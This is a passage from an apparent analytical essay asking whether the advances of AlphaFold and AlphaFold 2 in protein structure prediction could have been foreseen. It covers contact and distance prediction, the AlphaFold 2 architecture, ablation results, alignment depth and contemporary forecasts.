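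They attribute the plateau to experimental uncertainty rather than a failure of the methods. The number of poor models was still falling in 2024 while the top scores stayed the same, as one would expect at a limit. Eighteen of the 21 proteins or domains whose best model scored below 90 came from proteins of at least 500 residues. In three cases the predictions were good enough to suggest corrections to the experimental structures.

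If a forecaster had seen AlphaFold 2 and assumed that its gain would repeat, they would have predicted a mean GDT_TS above the maximum of 100 on free-modelling targets in 2022.

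## How the first AlphaFold went beyond contacts

Someone who correctly forecast 70% contact precision for 2018 would still have had to guess what modellers could do with such contacts. The best evidence after CASP12 came from the assessors, who tested the groups' predicted contacts in Rosetta.

### Rosetta with the CASP12 contacts

Schaarschmidt and colleagues used lists of L/5 to 3L contacts from 32 groups. The largest gain over a run without contacts was 26 GDT_TS points. On T0915, the score rose from 35 to 52. Three of the protein's eight helices were well out of place in the model built without contacts, but the model built with them had the right fold.

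Contact lists helped much more on some targets than on others. On T0904, every list with a precision above 60% improved the model, while on T0941 hardly any list helped. T0866 was the one target where even near-perfect lists sometimes failed to help. The assessors left seven of the 14 targets out of part of their analysis because the models were poor overall. Proteins longer than 250 residues generally scored badly, even those with deep alignments.

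The best top-ranked score rose from 45 to 70 partly because of better model selection. Without contacts, Rosetta had already built a model that scored 63 but did not rank it among its top five.

A forecaster who read this in late 2017 could have suspected that something other than precision was holding the models back.

### Why a list of contacts leaves the fold open

The backbone of a 150-residue protein has two adjustable angles per residue, or about 300 in total. An L/5 list for that protein contains only 30 pairs of residues predicted to be within 8 ångströms of each other. At CASP12, even the best L/5 lists contained only 3% to 15% of a target's true contacts. Such a list gives no direct information about the distance between any other pair, which could be 9 ångströms or 60.

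Neighbouring contacts also provide largely the same information. If residues 20 and 60 touch, they are at most 8 ångströms apart. Successive residues are about 3.8 ångströms apart, so residues 21 and 59 can be at most 15.6 ångströms apart (8 + 3.8 + 3.8). Learning that they touch too only lowers this limit to 8. Learning that residues 80 and 120 touch lowers the limit for that pair to 8 from 152 ångströms, the length of the stretched-out chain between them.

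This could help explain the result for T0866. Two groups' L/2 lists for that protein both had 94% precision, but one group's contacts were spread over the whole map while the other's clustered in three places. The assessors measured the difference with an entropy score, which reflects how much the correct contacts narrow the possible distances across the protein. The lists scored 19.1 and 14.1, respectively. But the assessors could not isolate the effect of spread on the models, because the score also rises with the number of correct contacts and Rosetta had received the false contacts too.

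A longer list covers more of the protein but includes contacts that are less certain. The assessors found no single best length. For T0866, the leading groups' contacts helped most in lists of L/2 to 2L, while L/5 or L/2 worked best across the seven targets with better models.

Even many correct contacts may not help if the program never tries the right arrangement. In *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in their own system, MULTICOM, which came third at CASP13. They write that fragment assembly can fail on larger proteins with complicated folds despite many accurate contacts, and that building a model directly from the contacts worked better for such proteins. Their network also predicted contacts at five cut-offs between 6 and 10 ångströms, which approximates distance prediction,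 but it then merged these predictions into one map at 8 ångströms.

### Predicting distances

The first AlphaFold predicted a distance distribution for every pair of residues, which reduced both the problem of missing information and the difficulty of the search. Senior and colleagues describe a system that started much as Xu's contact predictor did, by building an alignment and fitting a Potts model to it. AlphaFold's network received all 484 coupling values for each pair, as well as the usual single score.

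The network had 220 residual blocks. Many of its windows were dilated, or spaced out to skip cells, so a window of nine cells could span an area of 17 by 17 and information travelled quickly across the map. To save memory, the network processed only a 64 by 64 square of the map at a time, covering the pairs between two stretches of 64 residues. This allowed a much deeper network than Xu's group had fitted on one graphics card in 2016. DeepMind also shifted the squares at random during training, which turned a single protein into thousands of different examples. To predict a whole protein, the program averaged many overlapping squares and the outputs of four separately trained networks.

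The system still relied on related sequences. In DeepMind's slides from the CASP13 meeting, *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling* by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, a single network's top L long-range contacts on 27 CASP12 domains had a precision of 50.7% with the alignment data and 13.6% without it. Averaging four networks raised the precision with alignment data only to 52.3%.

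### Turning distances into a potential

For each pair of residues, the network divided the range from 2 to 22 ångströms into 64 equal intervals and gave each a probability. AlphaFold converted these probabilities into a potential, a number that is lower for structures that fit the predictions better:

V = −Σ ln[ P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, alignment) / P_ref(dᵢⱼ | length) ]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between residues i and j in a candidate structure, and the sum runs over all pairs. P is the network's prediction. P_ref, the reference distribution, came from a smaller network that DeepMind trained on the same proteins without their sequences. Its inputs were little more than the protein's length and the two residues' positions in the chain, so it predicted how far apart such residues usually are. Dividing by P_ref stops the potential from favouring a distance merely because it is common.

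The following example uses invented numbers for one pair and only a few wide ranges:

| Distance | Predicted | Reference | −ln(predicted) | −ln(predicted / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 Å | 30% | 3% | 1.20 | −2.30 |
| 6–10 Å | 35% | 10% | 1.05 | −1.25 |
| 10–14 Å | 20% | 17% | 1.61 | −0.16 |
| 14–18 Å | 10% | 20% | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| over 18 Å | 5% | 50% | | |

The correction moves the potential's lowest point from 6–10 ångströms, the most likely range, to 2–6 ångströms, because the 30% probability of that shorter range is ten times its usual share.

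A contact predictor would reduce the same distribution to one number, a chance of about 48% that the residues are within 8 ångströms of each other. It might well leave the pair off its contact list, and it would discard information that AlphaFold kept, such as the 85% chance that the residues are within 14 ångströms.

AlphaFold also fitted a smooth curve through the values up to 18 ångströms and kept the potential flat beyond that. In the example, the curve falls from 0.69 at 16 ångströms to −0.16 at 12 and −1.25 at 8, so it steadily pulls together a pair that is too far apart. The contact reward that Baker's group used at CASP11 levelled off with distance and provided no such pull at long range. A protein of 150 residues has 11,175 of these curves, and summing them makes the total smoother and less sensitive to errors in any one curve.

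### Finding the structure

The full potential had two more terms. One favoured the backbone angles the network predicted, and the other, taken from Rosetta, kept atoms from overlapping. All three terms changed smoothly with the backbone angles, so the program could calculate how a small change in each angle would affect the potential. It then adjusted all the angles together to lower the potential, a procedure called gradient descent, and usually settled on a structure within a few hundred steps.

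The result depended on the starting angles, so the program repeated the descent from many starting points. It took some from the predicted angles and most from the best structures found so far, with random changes added. At CASP13 DeepMind made 5,000 runs per protein and kept the structure with the lowest potential. In DeepMind's tests, reusing the best structures added little, giving an average TM score of 0.641, against 0.636 for starting afresh each time.

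DeepMind also tested which parts of the potential mattered. Without the distance term, the average TM score fell to 0.27. Merging the 64 distance ranges into fewer, wider ones did little harm until fewer than six remained. Removing the reference distribution lowered accuracy only slightly, which is surprising because DeepMind had told the CASP13 meeting that the reference mattered, and *AlphaFold @ CASP13* describes its impact as large. The published test is the better evidence. It suggests that using approximate distances for nearly all pairs was the essential step, and that a forecaster did not need to foresee the finer details.

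### Equal contacts, better structures

DeepMind did not enter the contact category at CASP13, but it could calculate contact probabilities by adding up the part of each predicted distance distribution below 8 ångströms. For free-modelling targets, Evans and colleagues report a precision of 57.9% on the top L/2 long-range contacts, only 0.1 percentage points above the best other group. AlphaFold was slightly behind on borderline targets. Its structures were still much better than anyone else's, so a forecaster who knew every group's contact precision in advance could not have used it to pick the winner.

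Contact precision is too coarse to show all of AlphaFold's advantage. Senior and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 at CASP13 between the accuracy of the predicted distances and the TM score of the finished models.

On some proteins, AlphaFold's contacts were also clearly better. One example is T0990, which has 552 residues in three domains, with only about 40 related sequences for each. On these domains, AlphaFold's L/2 precision was 11 to 23 points above the next best group's, and its models scored 16 to 30 GDT_TS points higher, with one reaching 85. But AlphaFold used no templates, and it fell 35 and 38 points behind on two targets that had them. Repeated runs could also produce nearly the same wrong structure, which gave false confidence.

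DeepMind began CASP13 with two versions of fragment assembly and submitted models made by gradient descent only from target T0975 onwards, according to *De novo structure prediction with deep-learning based scoring* by Evans, Jumper and colleagues. The team discovered midway through the test that this simpler method worked, and later found that it had outperformed fragment assembly in every category. If DeepMind's own researchers did not expect this at the start, an outside forecaster could hardly have expected it in 2017.

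### Xu's distances and Zhang's contacts

Xu's group had independently moved to distances, but used them differently. AlQuraishi explains in his 2019 letter that Xu's program calculated the mean and variance of each predicted distribution and turned them into a lower and an upper bound. It passed the bounds to CNS, a program that laboratories use to determine structures from experimental data. In the example above, the mean is about 9 ångströms and the standard deviation about 4.5. With bounds one standard deviation from the mean, CNS would treat all distances from 4.5 to 13.5 ångströms as equally good, while AlphaFold's potential would give the short end a better score. AlQuraishi had first written that Xu kept only the most likely distance, which made the difference between the two methods look larger than it was.

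Zhao and Xu had already published a way to turn predicted distances into a potential specific to the protein being modeled in 2012. Their neural network used no coevolution data, and they used the potential to rank candidate structures. Xu's group thus had experience with both main ideas, distance prediction by residual networks and protein-specific potentials, but did not fold its CASP13 models with such a potential. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the parts of an advance can exist for years before anyone combines them successfully.

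Yang Zhang's group came second with yes-or-no contacts and a much more elaborate folding program. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* describes the group's main pipeline, C-I-TASSER. C-I-TASSER searched for templates, built a deep alignment and predicted contacts with several methods, including a residual network. It cut fragments from the templates and rearranged them in a long random search, guided by the contacts and general rules about protein structure. It then grouped similar models, reassembled a representative one and refined its atoms.

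Slides by Pearce, Zheng and colleagues, titled *Zhang Groups*, show that the contact potential in this search had three slopes and extended to 80 ångströms, so a predicted contact could pull together residues that were still far apart. The group's other server, QUARK, used contacts in a similar way. *Improving fragment-based ab initio protein structure assembly using low-accuracy contact-map predictions* reports that QUARK had a higher average GDT_TS on 64 difficult CASP13 targets than any other server, including Xu's. A good folding program could therefore make up for less detailed predictions.

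Zhang's method still had weaknesses that better folding alone could not fix. *Deep-learning contact-map guided protein structure prediction in CASP13* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that contact predictions near the ends of chains were often poor because few sequences covered those regions. It also calls for better ways to divide proteins into domains and reassemble them, a step AlphaFold avoided by folding whole chains.

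### Could the two together have matched AlphaFold?

AlQuraishi argued after CASP13 that Xu's and Zhang's groups together knew enough to build a system that "would have perhaps rivaled AlphaFold", though he called the idea highly speculative. Xu's group had the more informative predictions, and Zhang's group had the better folding program.

Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues came closest to a test a year later, in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted inter-residue orientations* (2019). They obtained distance predictions and models for the CASP13 free-modelling targets from Xu's public server, then used the same distances to fold the proteins with their own method, trRosetta, which uses Rosetta's energy function. They also trained new networks, starting with a basic one that predicted only distances and was about as accurate on contacts as earlier methods.

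| Predictions | Folding method | Average TM score |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from Xu's server | CNS | 0.36 |
| Distances from Xu's server | trRosetta | 0.45 |
| Zhang's contacts, at CASP13 | C-I-TASSER | 0.491 |
| Distances from the basic new network | trRosetta | 0.537 |
| AlphaFold's distances, at CASP13 | AlphaFold | 0.587 |
| Distances from the full new network | trRosetta | 0.592 |
| Distances and orientations from the full new network | trRosetta | 0.625 |

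The later run in the second row started from unusually weak models, which averaged 0.36, whereas Xu's server had averaged 0.474 in the actual competition. This weakens the row as evidence against AlQuraishi's claim, even though Xu's distances with a better folding method did not match Zhang's server. If trRosetta had improved the competition models by the same 0.09, they would have averaged about 0.56, close to AlphaFold, but nobody knows whether the gain would have carried over.

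Yang and colleagues' basic network, which did not predict orientations (the angles at which residues face each other), closed about half the gap between Zhang's server and AlphaFold. This gives another estimate of how well a joint Xu–Zhang system would have done, but it is probably too high. Yang and colleagues had more sequence data than the CASP13 entrants, and they followed AlphaFold in turning the whole distance distribution into a potential. Anyone building a joint system before CASP13 would have had to work out that step themselves or take it from the 2012 work.

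So the two groups together would probably have beaten either one alone. It is much less certain that they would have matched AlphaFold, and closing half the gap is a more defensible guess than closing all of it.

### Was DeepMind's entry foreseeable?

DeepMind apparently started the project around the end of 2016, when CASP12 was finishing and Xu's preprint on residual networks had just come out. Protein folding was a good candidate for the company's next famous problem after Go, and CASP offered a respected public test. In their slides for the CASP13 meeting, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, Evans, Jumper and colleagues described protein folding as a central problem in biology with "clear goals and rich data".

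Anyone could have made this argument beforehand, but it would have applied to other scientific problems too, and it didn't indicate when the advance would come. People close to the project had better information. David Jones, whose group had won the contact category at CASP11, advised DeepMind. But even specialists could be surprised. AlQuraishi recalls hearing the question "What just happened?" at the meeting, and says some of his colleagues had expected Xu to win.

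AlQuraishi estimated that a new team as good as the best existing ones enters the field perhaps once a decade. With a CASP round every two years, that implies a rough base rate of at most about 20% per round. A forecaster could have raised the estimate for 2018 because deep learning had just begun to work on proteins and several companies were good at deep learning. Even so, a strong newcomer was a reasonable possibility but not the most likely outcome, and it was even less likely that the newcomer would be DeepMind.

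### What DeepMind's resources added

AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas, such as using the full distance distribution, and half from sophisticated engineering of the network. In a 2019 letter, he credited the network's depth, its dilated windows, its efficient use of memory and DeepMind's skill at searching for good settings.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report that all three of the leading groups they compared (AlphaFold, Zhang's and Xu's) used residual networks with dilation, although AlQuraishi wrote that nobody had yet applied such techniques to protein structure. AlphaFold's contact precision was also no better than Xu's. The engineering may have made AlphaFold's predicted distances more accurate in ways that contact scores don't measure, but it did not give DeepMind a general lead in finding contacts.

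The final system also didn't need extraordinary computing power. Senior and colleagues trained each network for about five days on eight graphics processors, or roughly 40 processor-days, and used four networks together. A well-equipped university group could have done that training. But these figures exclude the computing used for designs that DeepMind dropped or replaced, including a network that generated protein fragments and another that scored finished structures directly.

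AlQuraishi thought this capacity for trial and error was decisive. He estimated that the team had about ten researchers, compared with perhaps a few hundred in academic groups, but it could test ideas quickly and had software engineers of a kind that university laboratories rarely employ. He also predicted that academic groups would soon make large gains if half of AlphaFold's advantage came from simple ideas. As he predicted, academic groups soon caught up. By November 2019, Yang and colleagues had exceeded AlphaFold's average on the CASP13 targets, though they had the advantage of newer data and already knew the main ideas. DeepMind's resources seem to have mattered more for discovering the method than for running it.

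### The two-year cycle

CASP may have slowed the academic groups. AlQuraishi complained that these groups guarded their discoveries until each round's results came out, so the field learned from them only once every two years. Researchers at DeepMind could presumably share results with each other all the time. He thought the combined benefit of better predictions and better folding might not have appeared until CASP14 if DeepMind had not taken part.

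The groups did share some of their methods, though, and ideas that became public soon after one CASP round could spread before the next. Xu's group posted its residual network in September 2016, and by CASP13 the other leading groups were using similar ones. But Xu's preprint on folding with distances came out after the groups had submitted their CASP13 models, too late for Zhang to try the distances in his own program.

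A forecaster could have noticed this delay in 2017. At any moment the academic groups together knew more than any single entry showed, so a newcomer who read all their papers and combined the best ideas could make more than the usual progress in one round.

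## What AlphaFold 2 needed beyond the methods of 2017

A newcomer who combined the best published ideas might have come close to the first AlphaFold, but would not have produced AlphaFold 2. For CASP14, DeepMind replaced the convolutional network and the separate folding step with a single network that predicts atomic coordinates from an alignment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describes this network.

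### From an alignment to coordinates

The network works on two tables. One is the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other, the pair table, has a cell for every pair of residues and stores what the network has inferred about their relationship, including how far apart they probably are. Each cell in either table holds a list of numbers. The network starts from the sequences themselves, without coupling scores, and can also use up to four templates.

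A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, updates both tables again and again. The blocks rely mainly on attention, a technique from language processing. Unlike a convolution with its fixed window, attention lets a cell draw on distant cells as easily as on near ones, and the network calculates from the data how much each should count:

weight of j for i = exp(sᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + bᵢₖ)

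Here sᵢⱼ is a learned score for how relevant cell j is to cell i, and the new value for i is a weighted average over all the cells. The extra term bᵢⱼ comes from the pair table. If three residues have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights without the extra term are 79%, 11% and 11%. If the pair table adds 2 to the second residue's score because that residue seems to be close by, the weights become 47%, 47% and 6%. A tentative guess about the structure therefore changes how the network processes the alignment.

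AlphaFold 2 applies attention separately along the rows and columns of the alignment, which reduces computation. An alignment of 500 sequences and 150 residues has 75,000 cells. Comparing every cell with every other would require about 5.6 billion comparisons, but comparing each cell only with those in its own row and column requires about 49 million.

The alignment also updates the pair table. For two positions, the network multiplies the numbers for the two residues within each sequence and adds up the results over all the sequences. If those numbers recorded only which amino acid was present, the sums would count how often each pair of amino acids occurs at those positions, which is the data that mutual information and Potts models use. AlphaFold 2 learns which numbers to multiply, and repeats the step in every block as both tables improve.

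Another update uses geometry. If residue 20 is 5 ångströms from residue 70, and residue 70 is 6 ångströms from residue 110, then residues 20 and 110 can be at most 11 ångströms apart. A program that predicts each distance separately can easily break this rule. In AlphaFold 2, each pair's update draws on the other two sides of every triangle the pair forms with a third residue. This gives the network the information it needs to make the distances consistent, though it doesn't guarantee that they will be.

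The next part, the structure module, builds the coordinates. It treats each residue's backbone as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and eight rounds of updates move them into place. The chain can break during these updates, whereas the first AlphaFold turned the joints of an intact chain. In an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, compares the earlier method to moving a robot arm with 900 joints. Because the pieces can move independently, the module needs far fewer steps than the first AlphaFold did. Its own kind of attention, invariant point attention, uses positions in space and gives the same answer however the whole protein is turned or shifted.

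The network then feeds its output back in and runs three more times, a procedure called recycling. To track how the prediction changes, DeepMind trained extra structure modules to produce a structure after each of the 192 block passes. For one CASP14 target, a bacterial transporter, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the helices and strands almost until the end.

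DeepMind trained all of this end to end, meaning that errors in the final coordinates adjusted the parameters of every part. The main training error is

average over all k and i of min(dₖᵢ, cap)

where dₖᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i after lining up residue k with its true position. Suppose a model gets both halves of a protein exactly right but sets them at the wrong angle to each other. From any residue's viewpoint its own half is perfect, so about half the comparisons show no error, and the cap limits the penalty for the rest. This rewards correct local detail even when the overall arrangement is still wrong.

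DeepMind trained the network in two further ways that used sequences without known structures. It hid parts of the alignments and trained the network to fill them in. It also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the experimental structures.

### Which parts mattered

DeepMind retrained the network with individual parts removed and compared the results on 87 CASP14 domains and 2,261 other protein chains. Jumper and colleagues chart the losses and conclude that many different mechanisms contribute. Jumper later gave figures for some of the losses in the interview and in a 2025 talk, *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*. He puts AlphaFold 2's whole lead over the first AlphaFold at about 30 GDT points. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test in the 2021 paper that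 changed only the alignments, without retraining the networks.

| Removed or replaced | Loss in GDT points |
|---|---|
| Raw alignment, replaced by pairwise statistics | 1 to 2 |
| Invariant point attention | 2 to 3 |
| Invariant point attention and recycling together | 12 to 15 |
| Either of two databases with environmental sequences | 0.4 or 0.7 |
| Both of those databases | 6.1 |

No single idea explains AlphaFold 2's improvement. The worst version in the retraining tests lost only about half the lead, and Jumper recalls that none fell to the level of the first AlphaFold. But a small loss doesn't prove that a part was unimportant. Jumper says the team solved most problems in two ways, so removing one solution could have little effect unless the other was removed too.

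Accounts differ on how much recycling helped. Jumper and colleagues write that it contributes markedly to accuracy. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi, who reviewed their paper, reads the same chart they do as showing almost no loss without recycling, as long as invariant point attention is kept. He also finds that the fill-in training mattered most for shallow alignments, though it didn't help when there was only a single sequence.

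The small loss from using pairwise statistics is the most surprising result for judging foreseeability. In December 2020, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* ranked the use of the raw alignment as the most important new idea, though it was based only on DeepMind's talk and warned that its ranking could be wrong. If Jumper's figure is right, a network given pairwise statistics like those contact predictors used in 2017 would have come within a couple of points of AlphaFold 2. That would mean the standard inputs already contained the information needed for near-experimental accuracy, but the field lacked a network that could use it.

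AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's next system, supports this reading. It has only four blocks for processing the alignment, fewer than AlphaFold 2, but still has 48 for residue pairs (Abramson 2024). Jumper says that AlphaFold 2 mostly worked on geometry after the first few layers, and that reducing the alignment processing improved performance.

More training data can't explain the leap either. Jumper says the two AlphaFolds trained on the same experimental structures. He also cites an experiment from AlQuraishi's laboratory, probably by Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, who built and retrained an open copy of AlphaFold 2. In that experiment, AlphaFold 2's design was at least as accurate as the first AlphaFold when trained on 1% of the available structures. The fraction is uncertain, because in the 2026 interview Jumper puts the subset at about 15,000 structures, which would be closer to 10%. Either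 figure implies that the new design was worth at least a tenfold increase in data.

### What was public in 2017 and 2018

A forecaster could have read about several of AlphaFold 2's ideas in advance, though few of them before 2018.

| Idea | End of 2017 | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Transformers, for translation | Also networks trained to fill in hidden words |
| End-to-end folding | No known model | Two models, neither competitive |
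| Learning from raw alignments | Summary statistics were standard | Simple versions |
| Networks built to handle rotation in space | Little | Early general-purpose designs |
| Triangle updates for residue pairs | Not public | Not public |

Researchers at Google published the transformer, a network built almost entirely from attention, in June 2017. It soon became the standard in language processing, and a forecaster could reasonably have guessed that someone would try it on proteins, whose sequences are also written as strings of letters. That guess would not have justified expecting a large improvement, because a plain transformer is about as accurate as the older convolutional networks, as Jumper said in his 2025 talk. The gain came from adapting attention to proteins, for example through the triangle updates and the exchange between the two tables.

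Learning from raw alignments began modestly in 2018, when Claudio Mirabello and Björn Wallner posted rawMSA, a method that predicted contacts and other features directly from aligned sequences. By 2020 the idea was spreading. A team at Facebook trained a transformer to fill in hidden parts of alignments at about the same time as DeepMind did, apparently independently. Learning from raw alignments would therefore probably have reached structure prediction within a few years without AlphaFold 2.

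### The early end-to-end models

AlQuraishi posted the first end-to-end model, RGN, as a preprint in early 2018. It used a recurrent network to process the protein chain one residue at a time, then built the backbone atom by atom in a single pass. This took only milliseconds, but the model could not go back and correct errors. As he explains in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, recurrent networks are also poor at capturing interactions between distant parts of the chain, which largely determine a protein's fold.

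A few months later, John Ingraham and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with NEMO, which simulated folding in about 200 small steps, using a learned energy function to move the chain toward lower energy. AlphaFold 2's eight rounds fall between the two approaches, correcting the structure repeatedly without imitating the physical path by which a protein folds.

At the end of 2018, a forecaster had good reason to discount both models, because they had scored poorly and every leading group at CASP13 had folded its proteins in a separate step. Even in 2021, Jumper and colleagues wrote that earlier methods for predicting coordinates directly were less accurate than traditional pipelines.

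RGN and NEMO also gave up most of the evolutionary information, so their poor scores did not show that end-to-end training was a bad idea. AlQuraishi later wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that giving up this information may have been a strategic mistake. A very careful forecaster could have noticed that nobody had published a test of end-to-end folding with a full alignment, and given the combination some chance of working. The forecaster could not have estimated that chance from the published scores.

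### How DeepMind got there

DeepMind had by then tried something close to the missing test. In about October 2018, the team fed the first AlphaFold's predicted distances into an early structure module, according to the slides of Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024). The result was around 2 GDT points worse than the published system, but it convinced the team that end-to-end prediction would work.

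This was about two months before the CASP13 results came out. A forecaster at the end of that round would have seen two uncompetitive academic models, while DeepMind privately had a prototype almost as good as the system that had just won. Had the prototype's result been public, it would have been much better evidence about the next round than any trend line, but it would hardly have suggested a gain of 30 points, since the prototype was slightly worse than its predecessor.

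After the first AlphaFold, the team also spent time predicting structures without any evolutionary data. This was harder, but it led them to build physical knowledge into the network and abandon their carefully tuned older system. When they returned to alignments, they started again with fill-in training and attention along rows and columns, which Jumper reports was almost immediately better than their earlier work. At one stage the network combined attention with convolutions, which had driven progress since 2016. Somebody tried deleting the convolutions, and accuracy improved even though the network now had fewer parameters, so the convolutions had probably become a hindrance.

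Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that nine out of ten ideas turn out to be wrong even for a very successful researcher. In the 2025 talk he described the system as improving about 1% at a time. Much of the progress therefore looked gradual from inside DeepMind, as Christiano's view would suggest, while outsiders saw only the combined result of two years' work. Jumper was one of the winners and was recalling events several years later, and successful projects tend to look more orderly in hindsight. But removing most parts of the system one at a time reduced its accuracy only slightly, which fits his account.

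The final training run was fairly modest. It used 128 of Google's TPU cores for about 11 days, or roughly 1,400 core-days, compared with about 40 processor-days for each of the first AlphaFold's networks. Jumper considers this within reach of academic groups and says the ideas that failed used more resources. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi concluded that excellent software engineering had made brute force unnecessary, nearly the reverse of what he had expected. He thought universities would find this engineering harder to copy than the computing. A forecaster who tracked only the price of processors would therefore have missed much of what held other groups back.

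### Alignment depth as the main obstacle

In 2017 the most visible obstacle to better predictions was a shortage of related sequences, since alignment depth explained about 56% of the variation in contact precision at CASP12. CASP's organisers had hoped that progress would come mainly from growing databases.

Better methods mattered more than additional sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences at a typical position, but improves only slightly beyond about 100. They suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the rough fold and can then refine the details largely without it.

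A forecaster could have tracked the fall in the number of sequences needed. MetaPSICOV's developers estimated that it had lowered the number from about 600 to 200, and in 2016 Xu's network succeeded with about 65 on one protein. AlphaFold 2's threshold was lower still, at about 30. These figures are only roughly comparable, since the groups counted sequences differently and had different standards of success. Still, the first three gave a forecaster in 2017 grounds to doubt that shallow alignments would block progress for long.

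Depth continued to matter, however. AlQuraishi's first impression, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, was that accuracy had become almost independent of it, which was too strong. The best evidence is a viral protein of 2,180 residues, which the CASP14 organisers had split into nine domains. In their account of the round, Jumper and colleagues explain that searching with the sequences of single domains found very few relatives for four of them, while searching with the whole protein found many more. They cut the domains' columns out of the larger alignment and predicted each domain again:

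| Domain | GDT_TS, domain search | GDT_TS, whole-protein search |
|---|---|---|
| T1033 | 44.0 | 89.0 |
| T1039 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| T1040 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| T1043 | 16.6 | 76.2 |

Three of the four improved greatly, and one went from a meaningless model to a good one.

ORF8 was a milder case. The first search found only 19 sequences, and the network's confidence was low. The team added five more sequences and tried an experimental version of the network that produces several answers. The submitted model scored 87.0. Across all the CASP14 domains, such manual work added only 1.14 points to the average, too little to suggest that experts had rescued a weaker program. By the end of the round, an improved automatic system did nearly as well without manual help.

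### Sequences from soil and seawater

Much of the growth in sequence data came from metagenomics, the sequencing of DNA from whole environmental samples without isolating the organisms. AlphaFold 2 used environmental sequences from the databases BFD and MGnify. BFD contains about 2.2 billion protein sequences grouped into 66 million families, drawn from ordinary protein databases and from catalogues of soil, marine and other environmental sequences.

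When DeepMind repeated its CASP14 predictions without BFD, the average score fell by 0.4 points, and without MGnify it fell by 0.7. The databases overlap, so either could largely replace the other. With both removed, the average fell by 6.1 points. Most targets hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points, which matches the CASP organisers' findings from 2018. Taking 6 points from AlphaFold 2's average of 88 leaves about 82, so metagenomics accounts for only a small part of its lead.

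DeepMind also had no exclusive access to these sequences. Other CASP teams used BFD, and Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020) stress in their *AlphaFold 2* slides that all the inputs were publicly available. Most of the inputs were not new either. BFD's builders took the main protein collection from a November 2017 release and a large set of environmental sequences from May 2017, while the experimental structures used for training ran only to April 2018. The ordinary sequence database was a 2020 edition, so nobody can say exactly how AlphaFold 2 would have done with the data of 2017. But it would probably have done nearly as well, since removing MGnify, the newer environmental source, lowered the score by less than a point. That weakens any forecast that tied the date of the breakthrough to when enough data would arrive.

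### Folding without coevolution

According to the same slides, AlphaFold 2 is still fairly accurate when given only a profile, the frequency of each amino acid at each position. A profile doesn't show which positions change together, so this accuracy suggests that the network had learned a good deal about which sequences go with which structures.

Jinbo Xu's group found something similar with the older kind of network. In work published in 2021, it trained a very large residual network and tested it on 32 free-modelling targets from CASP13. The network found the right fold for 26 of them with coevolution data, and still did so for 18 without it.

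Xu's result matters because it doesn't depend on DeepMind's new design. Residual networks could do more than their 2017 scores suggested, and they could partly make up for missing coevolution. The 56% figure from CASP12 therefore described the programs of 2016 and was a poor guide to what later programs could do with alignments of the same depth. But getting the fold right is a low standard compared with AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the work appeared too late to help anyone forecasting in 2018. The group could perhaps have tried the experiment earlier, but few people had a reason to remove coevolution, the information that seemed to matter most.

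### The CASP14 runners-up

The results of the other leading groups at CASP14 are the best estimate of where the older approach stood in 2020. David Baker's group came second with a system descended from trRosetta. It still folded the protein in a separate step, but it now took templates directly as input, as AlphaFold 2 did.

Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next best method, leaving out the worst 5% of residues in each model. Baker's model of T0806, the single best prediction of 2014, had an error close to the latter, at 2.9 ångströms over most of the chain. In six years, that accuracy had become typical for a leading group. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because the 2020 median includes targets with good templates.

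They did worse on free-modelling targets alone, where the leading entrants in the distance category reached a GDT_TS of about 50 by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' conversion. The second-best group's scores ranged from about 20, which is no better than chance, to the mid-80s. AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 on some of the targets where that group scored lowest.

In 2018 AlQuraishi expected the field to reach a median error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he judged that the runner-up was about there. His figure covers whole chains, which makes errors larger. AlphaFold 2's median by that measure was 1.6 ångströms. If the runner-up's error of 2.8 ångströms grows in the same proportion as AlphaFold 2's when whole chains are counted, it becomes about 4.7. The older approach had therefore come reasonably close to his 2022 forecast two years early.

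The best academic models of 2020 are an imperfect guide to what would have happened without DeepMind. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* attributes much of the Baker group's progress between CASP13 and CASP14 to the first AlphaFold, whose ideas the group had used in trRosetta. Without DeepMind, the academic models would probably have been less accurate.

Specialists disagreed about how long academic groups would have needed to match AlphaFold 2. Soon after CASP14, AlQuraishi guessed ten years and a friend of his guessed two. After reading the full paper, AlQuraishi settled on at least five or six, which means about 2026. Baker's group published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in the summer of 2021, but it had already heard DeepMind describe the main ideas, so its speed is weak evidence of how soon anyone would have found them independently.

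## What people forecast at the time

Estimates of how long academic groups would have needed to match AlphaFold 2 came after it had won. Statements from before each result are better evidence of what the public record suggested, because nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome. Forecasts can be checked on the direction, size and date of progress and on which group would achieve it, but most forecasters committed themselves on only one or two of these.

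### Before CASP13

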